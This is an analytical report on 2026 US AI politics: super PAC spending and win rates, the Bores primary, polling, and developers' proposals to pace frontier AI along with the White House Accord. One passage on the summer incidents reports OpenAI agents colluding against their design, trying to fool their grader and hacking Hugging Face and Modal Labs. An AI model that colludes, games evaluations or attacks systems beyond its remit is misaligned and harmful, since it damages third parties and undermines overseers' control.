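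A poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by Guardrails Action and the polling group Data for Progress gives McCoy's view some support. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* reports that about three in five agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival. But it is easy to agree with a statement that a pollster reads out, and few people in the British survey on causes of extinction named AI without prompting. The figures also don't show whether the worried voters are the same people who oppose data centres. The best evidence would be a poll that asked those opponents about testing, audits and liability.

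For now, the two movements mainly share an opponent. This helps a coalition somewhat, because a politician who has seen a colleague lose an election over a data centre will be more hesitant to do AI companies a favour on another issue. But a shared opponent gives the politician no reason to choose a good safety law over a bad one.

### Two networks of super PACs

Each side of the argument over AI regulation had a network of political committees, with separate arms for each party. The first network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Stan reports that it wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Public First started a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic's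 chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit, Public First Action.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter safeguards, and no freeze on state laws without adequate federal ones | Light federal rules that override state laws |
| Best-known backers | Anthropic and Dario Amodei | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans |
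| Reported spending | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%) |

NDTV Profit reports the spending and the results. The two spending totals add up to at least $117 million, but a tracker cited by Stan counts only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger sum probably includes other expenses, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race.

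The count of winners dates from the days after the election, when two races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided. If its candidates won both, its total would rise to 43 wins out of 48, or 90 per cent. By share of candidates who won, it did much better than its rival.

### Why win rates mislead

A win rate depends heavily on which races a group enters. If a network backs 40 candidates who are certain to win and 8 in close races, and all 8 lose, it can still announce an 83 per cent win rate, nearly as high as Leading the Future's.

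This problem has already arisen with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. Its spokesman claimed victory in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 per cent. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

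White finds the same pattern among the AI committees, which won all the races that were safe for their candidates. In competitive races, most of the crypto and AI money backed losers. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, according to Stan. Its affiliates also spent $4.8 million supporting Graham. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that the AI networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

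Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* cites a New York Times analysis finding that the two networks spent $52.6 million in seats unlikely to change parties. Such seats may be safe for a party but not for a particular candidate, because the primary often decides who goes to Congress and may be fiercely contested. Money that helps someone win a close primary may matter a good deal, whereas money for a candidate who is sure to win buys at most some goodwill. Sledge found that most of the networks' primary spending went to races whose outcome was in doubt.

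Public First's lower win rate may therefore partly reflect harder races. One of its main beneficiaries, the Democrat Valerie Foushee, narrowly won her primary in North Carolina. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major AI laws in California and Colorado, also won seats with its support. But even in a close race, a victory doesn't show that the spending caused it, because nobody knows how these candidates would have done without it.

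Candidates who take a group's money don't necessarily vote the way it wants. In Utah, Leading the Future was a major backer of Ben McAdams, who says he wants federal guardrails. In Florida, it supported Byron Donalds, who later came out in favour of state AI regulation.

### Alex Bores's defeat

The most expensive AI fight of the year was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. One candidate was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Fortune (2026) reports that all super PACs supporting him spent a total of $19 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote.

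Bores's loss counted as a victory for Leading the Future, but the district was going to elect a supporter of AI regulation whichever of the two candidates won. Lasher had co-sponsored Bores's AI law, and after winning he pledged to pursue the same agenda in Congress.

The attack may have been meant to frighten other legislators, who might decide against an AI bill rather than face $8 million of hostile advertising. Supporters of regulation argue that it backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode says the backlash lifted Bores to within a few thousand votes of winning, and notes that Leading the Future didn't celebrate. An article on Encode's website cites an anonymous source who thought the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

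Calvin has an interest in this reading, and Public First also failed to get what it wanted. Adam Kovacevich, who runs an industry group, told Fortune that Public First had hoped to boast of electing an AI regulation champion. Donors' later decisions are stronger evidence that the attack hurt the super PAC behind it. After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman abandoned a planned second donation of $25 million and wrote to staff that the super PAC had become a distraction. In October its only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

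### What the voters were saying

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* cites another exit-poll result, that 56 per cent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. AI seems to have become more salient, since a year earlier it ranked well below unemployment and climate change among people's concerns.

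The second figure probably overstates the change, though. People tend to say yes when a pollster asks whether a serious subject influenced them, and they can name many major factors. The question also combined AI with data centres, so the results don't distinguish voters worried about runaway models from those worried about their electricity bills. And people can believe AI does harm without supporting any particular remedy.

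The candidates' results are even weaker evidence of voters' views on AI policy. Fortune (2026) reported during the Illinois primaries in March that advertisements from AI and crypto super PACs seldom mentioned their industries and instead featured promises to stand up to Trump and support liberal policies. A voter could therefore follow an AI super PAC's advice without knowing the group had anything to do with AI.

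*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) presents anger over data centres as one cause of the Democrats' victories. This is plausible, but Democrats did well almost everywhere and won most close races, so a list of winners who attacked data centres cannot establish it. A better test would compare these candidates with Democrats who ran in similar places and did not raise the subject.

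### Whether Anthropic's money compromises the cause

The campaign for regulation now depends partly on a company that would itself be regulated. White told WYSU (2026) that the contest between the networks "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". If she is right, voters watched two developers fight over which rules would suit them, while one of them claimed to speak for the public.

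The objection is especially strong against this coalition. FLI kept companies out of New Orleans because it thought their money would come to dominate, and Public First is backed by such money. In the Guardrails Action poll, about three-quarters of voters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had help from super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, a description that fits both networks. Progressives also have a more specific grievance, because a Public First committee spent more than $1.6 million helping Foushee, a member of the House Democrats' commission on AI, defeat Nida Allam, a challenger from the left.

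Anthropic defends its gift to Public First Action by saying that it could not "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent vast sums. It also stipulated that the gift must not pay for election campaigns, but this condition achieves less than it appears to, because covering a nonprofit's other costs frees other donors' money for elections. The first argument is better, because Leading the Future said at the start that it had $140 million committed, and without Public First it would have had little organised opposition on a comparable scale.

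A stronger reply is that if Anthropic's money was meant to buy the goodwill of the rest of the coalition, it did not work. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September said that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules" and asked for compulsory audits of all of them. The plaintiffs in San Francisco named Anthropic as a defendant.

The influence of Public First's money on candidates is harder to rule out. Candidates who want mandatory testing can expect its help, but those who want to halt frontier development altogether probably can't, since a halt would close the main business of the group's best-known backer. The money could therefore narrow the range of opinion in Congress even if no campaign group changes its position.

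### Whether safety is becoming a Democratic issue

The Declaration's appeal depends on having supporters in both parties. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an FLI spokesman who named Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Sanders as people fighting for the same thing. The election may have made this bipartisan support harder to sustain. Most Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, while dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology industry. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said the new majority must protect Americans from "AI billionaires".

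Two days after the vote, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to the Democratic leaders in Congress, Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries. Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, reports that the groups wanted committee chairs who would support binding rules, protect state laws and refuse money from technology super PACs. The organisers had a practical reason to write only to Democrats, whose party would choose the chairs. But September's letter had gone to the leaders of both parties, and Republicans who see a letter sent only to Democrats may conclude that the campaign is a Democratic one.

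Climate policy is a worrying precedent for campaigners. American conservatives and liberals disagreed less about the environment in the early 1990s than they did later, and party leaders' positions helped drive them apart. Trump's opposition to binding AI rules could similarly divide them over AI.

Republican voters and legislators have not followed him yet. In the Guardrails Action poll, majorities of Republicans in all three states thought AI could threaten human survival, and about three in five disliked candidates backed by AI money. Doug Fiefia won a seat in the Utah Senate after defying the White House over his AI bill. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* cites the Senate's near-unanimous 2025 vote against the moratorium, though the moratorium's sponsor had already given up on it.

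These replies show that the issue was not yet partisan among voters, and that some Republicans can survive supporting regulation. This may change once Democrats start writing the bills. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) reported in December that the party was preparing to act on AI when it took over Congress in the new year.

Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said that no AI law could pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He was right, though he was defending a network that had lost its biggest bets. Democrats will need Republican senators to pass a bill, and more of them to override a Trump veto. The Declaration's conservative signatories are therefore more useful to the coalition after the Democratic victory than before it, provided they can persuade Republicans in office as well as those surveyed in polls.

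## Developers' calls in 2026 to pace AI development

The Future of Life Institute mostly kept AI companies out of its pro-human coalition. In 2026, some of those companies' staff and executives began to campaign for restraint, with an open letter in July and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive in September. Civil society groups had reason to be wary, because a human rights member had quit an earlier coalition led by technology companies.

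### Why Access Now left the Partnership on AI

Large technology companies, including Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, founded the Partnership on AI in September 2016 and invited others to join. By October 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, according to abangtechco's repost of a VentureBeat article, *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). The Partnership on AI's *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020) describes its purpose as making AI "fair, safe, just, and inclusive", which addresses the concerns of people who use either the safety frame or the rights frame.

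Access Now, an international digital rights group, was a member of the Partnership on AI for about a year. When it joined, it warned in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. In its resignation letter of October 2020, it said that civil society's role was shrinking, and that the Partnership had neither changed member companies' attitudes nor got them to consult civil society systematically. Members also disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group with firm positions. Access Now wanted human rights impact assessments and a ban on face recognition that enables mass surveillance. Governments were becoming more willing to impose such bans, so it expected to achieve more by working elsewhere.

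The Partnership's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied that it worked closely with companies to change their behaviour. It had also opposed using algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial, a position many rights groups share. But VentureBeat originally reported that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members contributed to its policy papers, so a campaign group could not easily show its supporters what it had won.

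A civil society group in a coalition led by companies therefore seems to need evidence that some company has acted differently because of it, a firm promise of consultation, the freedom to disagree in public, and some reason to think it could not achieve more outside. One resignation is thin evidence for these conditions, and other groups, including Human Rights Watch, remained members. Still, the conditions are a fair test of what developers proposed in 2026.

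### The July letter

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, signed only by people who work at frontier AI companies. thezvi gives the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. According to the letter, the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, after which AI could improve faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories' only request was that the American government back international work on technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

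SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that evening and found that 267 of them, nearly a quarter, had withheld their names. The total soon passed 1,200. thezvi quotes a count of 546 signatories from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or roughly 10, 3 and 2 per cent of their staff, based on LinkedIn headcounts. These shares are small, but the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Elon Musk's xAI was the only notable absence.

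Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter as companies, which neither had done with the 2023 pause letter. The new request placed no immediate burden on them. The American government would do the work, and any resulting tools would slow their rivals as well. OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", much as it had once said of independent review. The company had moved closer to its critics' view of what might be necessary, but not to their view of the timing.

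In 2025, Dean Ball objected to the proposed ban on superintelligence because its supporters could not say how it would work. By July 2026 he was working at OpenAI, and he signed a letter that asked for the mechanism they had lacked. He did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.

thezvi admires the letter for not spelling out the danger, because people with different fears could then sign it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, criticised it for the same reason. He thought the phrase "address emerging risks" would make the public think of models that break out of a test, while many signatories had the end of humanity in mind. Engineers who disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, he said, would not begin a joint statement by praising its effect on commuting.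 The letter probably would have lost signatories if it had been as blunt as he wanted, but a government that responds to it could reasonably address only the milder danger.

### "Pace" and "pause"

The pause letter called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, so anyone could see that the labs had not complied. Calls to "pace" development are harder to check because they specify neither a length of time nor a level of capability, and even a company that delays training its next model by a week has, in some sense, complied.

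The vagueness of "pace" made it useful to a coalition. One OpenAI signatory, who posts as viemccoy, said he did not favour stopping. Another, Micah Carroll, thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A letter calling for a pause would probably have lost viemccoy's signature, and one ruling out a pause might have lost Carroll's. Opponents also have less to mock in "pace" than they did in "pause", since someone who wants to pace AI plainly expects it to continue.

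People who agree on pacing may want to slow different activities. Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Musk said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a release would not reduce the danger the July letter describes, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

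In November OpenAI proposed a way to measure pace, which thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. It published figures showing how its models' perplexity had improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Companies or a regulator could in principle limit how quickly perplexity falls. But the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, and a company could keep perplexity steady while making the model much more capable in later training. Even a flawed measure is better than leaving "pace" undefined, because a company could be caught exceeding a numerical limit.

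### The incidents of the summer

A week before the letter, OpenAI had revealed that its own AI agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, describes about 1,200 agents working through a set of hacking tests called ExploitGym, most of them running an unreleased research model. OpenAI had meant them to work separately. La Tercera's *Dario Amodei pide bajar la velocidad de la IA* (2026) reports that they found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and looked for ways to fool the system that graded them. About 700 took part in the attack. Some ran experiments that hurt their own chances to help the group.

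Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names Modal Labs as a second company that the agents hacked. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei described Anthropic's own incidents as similar but less serious and blamed them partly on faulty training environments that the company had failed to filter out.

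People warning about AI risk could now name specific victims, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, but neither company seems to have become a prominent advocate for pacing. Most of the people who publicly drew lessons from the attack worked for the company responsible or its closest rival. Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said the industry might have to slow down while society adapted. It is not very surprising that the victims were less vocal, since a company can repair its servers after an attack and may have AI developers as customers. The firms also suffered nothing comparable to the loss of a son, which had drawn Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine into politics.

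Even so, campaigners cited the attack as evidence in their scripts and letters, and Amodei gave it as one of his two main reasons for changing his mind.

### Amodei's three steps

Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes its central demand: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too limited for researchers to seriously study deception or loss of control in them. By 2026, he thought researchers could learn a great deal from existing models, so an extra year or two would be worth having.

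His other reason for acting was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, which he said was starting to happen across the industry. He also estimated that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He sees unreleased models, but he offered this forecast as a judgement rather than a measurement.

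The essay proposes three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as its own staff, including desks, passes and company computers. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices. They could publish their findings without the company's approval, although the company could remove sensitive information. Amodei models this on banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks.

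In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advances. In Holland & Knight's example of such a limit, a model that can exploit software flaws by itself at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before its developer trained or released it further. Developers could also limit computing power or the use of AI in AI research.

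In the third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei thought a speed limit on self-improvement was just about possible, and compared it to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The treaties give some hope that rivals could agree on a limit, but compliance would be harder to check, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot measure how fast a model improves. Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China so that America would not lose its lead in a slowdown.

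Other chief executives quickly praised different parts of the essay. Altman agreed with the aim and said OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but didn't commit xAI to anything specific. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as a supporter. So only Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted the first step, and no company had committed to the second. Infobae pointed out that Amodei had not promised to slow Anthropic unilaterally.

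The heads of two large technology companies disagreed with the calls for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, became one of the leading voices against a slowdown and for light regulation, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, although his own chief scientist had signed the July letter. Huang has an obvious interest, since companies that train less will buy fewer chips. Amodei has interests as well, since his company was preparing to sell shares to the public when he published the essay.

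### When competitors agree to slow down

AI developers who would all prefer to slow down still have a reason to continue. Suppose two labs would both be safer if both slowed down. Each gains customers if it continues while the other slows, and falls behind if it slows alone, so both continue. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution is an agreement that the parties can enforce.

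An agreement among developers to pace AI development may be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of some agreements, but they condemn others automatically, without considering any justification, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could see a pacing agreement that way, because the companies would be promising one another to produce less, or more slowly. Good intentions might not help. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

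Some arrangements would carry much less antitrust risk. A company can decide on its own to admit evaluators or delay a model. Several companies can fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable, although the federal law on joint research gives them only partial protection. To set a real limit on pace, they would need the government, as Amodei said in a footnote that mentions mediation and antitrust waivers. He also argued that regulating all American frontier developers would be most effective, partly because it would cover those unwilling to cooperate. A law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since the companies would be following the law rather than an agreement among themselves.

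The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes a political version of the legal objection, arguing that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established firms from newcomers, which could not afford to follow the rules. In 2023, Spinellis made nearly the opposite complaint about the pause letter, that it would stop the leader while everyone else caught up. Either can be right, depending on the rule. A limit on the pace of frontier development mainly restricts the companies already at the frontier. Audits and paperwork burden small firms most if the law covers them, but the main duties in California's frontier law do not apply to small firms. The cartel charge is strongest against a private agreement among the leading companies, which would let them decide who counts as a newcomer.

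The article's doubts about the evaluators are harder to answer. METR, Amodei's example of a suitable organisation, says it takes no money from AI companies. But the article reports that METR receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic also hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, which gives Accenture a strong reason to keep Anthropic happy, regardless of any family ties.

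### Trump's accord and the charge of self-policing

Step two needed the American government's cooperation, which President Trump refused. Alberto quotes his explanation that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times also objected, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI and keep the country out of global governance. Amodei's wish to restrict chips made it easy to read the proposal that way.

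On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page text. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers as internal controls on dangerous capabilities, a team to check that these work, an external auditor and a board committee. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) also mentions audits and board oversight. None of these commitments limits how quickly a company may advance, which helps to explain why Nvidia and Meta could sign.

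The same day, Trump ordered federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. This may make things harder for the Future of Life Institute, whose 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence, because the administration would now use that term for AI in general.

Trump praised the arrangement as "self-policing", but civil society groups objected to it for that reason. Two weeks earlier, dozens of them had told the Senate that AI laboratories could not be trusted to set the rules. More than a year before the Accord, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) had explained the worry in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, arguing that weak rules can do as much harm as none because they make an industry look regulated and make stronger proposals seem less urgent. Their example was a Washington state law on face recognition,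 passed with Microsoft's support, which provided for optional audits when many advocates had wanted to stop the police from using the technology.

Some academic work supports this suspicion. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three chatbot developers. They found that the companies presented themselves as responsible stewards, spread responsibility among themselves, users and governments, and left it unclear who would answer for a failure. They interpreted what the companies wrote, so their study cannot show how the companies behave.

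Zuckerberg replied for the signatories at the White House. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, he said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needed confidence that the technology works as intended. This is a partial answer, because outside auditing is more than a company checking itself, but the company hires the auditor and no official can penalise it for ignoring the result. The magazine also reported that the White House was considering giving the commitments legal force. Amodei, who had signed, conceded much of the criticism two months later when he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". thezvi quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and notes that Amodei also opposed broad preemption of state laws.

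The Accord offers civil society very little by the standard that Access Now's resignation suggests. No civil society group signed it or has a role in any of its four layers. An interagency "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October, is to hear from public interest and religious organisations before it reports on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027. But Access Now had already found roughly this kind of one-time consultation inadequate.

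### What had happened by December 2026

| Commitment | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | At work, with less access than promised |
| Limits on pace agreed among companies | Nobody | None |
| Internal team and external auditor under the Accord | Six companies | Due by 31 December |
| Board committee to review compliance | The same six | To meet by 31 January 2027, if possible |
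| Alerts about serious AI incidents | The United States and China | Agreed, with key details unpublished |

The Accord's dates come from a 3 December meeting between officials and the signatories, described in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The dates make the text somewhat firmer, because an outsider can now tell whether a company is late.

The United States and China had agreed on the alert channel when Trump met Xi Jinping in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the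 channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow AI development in either country.

Anthropic eventually slowed its own development a little. On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Anthropic had also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. A delay costs a company money, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Meanwhile, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October, and OpenAI had released new versions of its models.

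Anthropic also adopted a rule that after training a model that advances the frontier, it waits 14 days before using that model for research on later ones, except for safety work. Amodei asked Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days. The difference matters if AI becomes very good at AI research. If a new model could build its successor in a day, a 14-day wait would still allow about 24 generations a year, while a 60-day wait would allow about six and a 90-day wait about four. Research could continue with older models during the wait, but people would have some time to study each new model before it helped to make another.

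Outsiders will have trouble confirming that a company observes such a wait, because it applies to the company's internal use of a model. Embedded evaluators could check if they have enough access. thezvi reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in without giving them the same access as employees, mainly to protect trade secrets.
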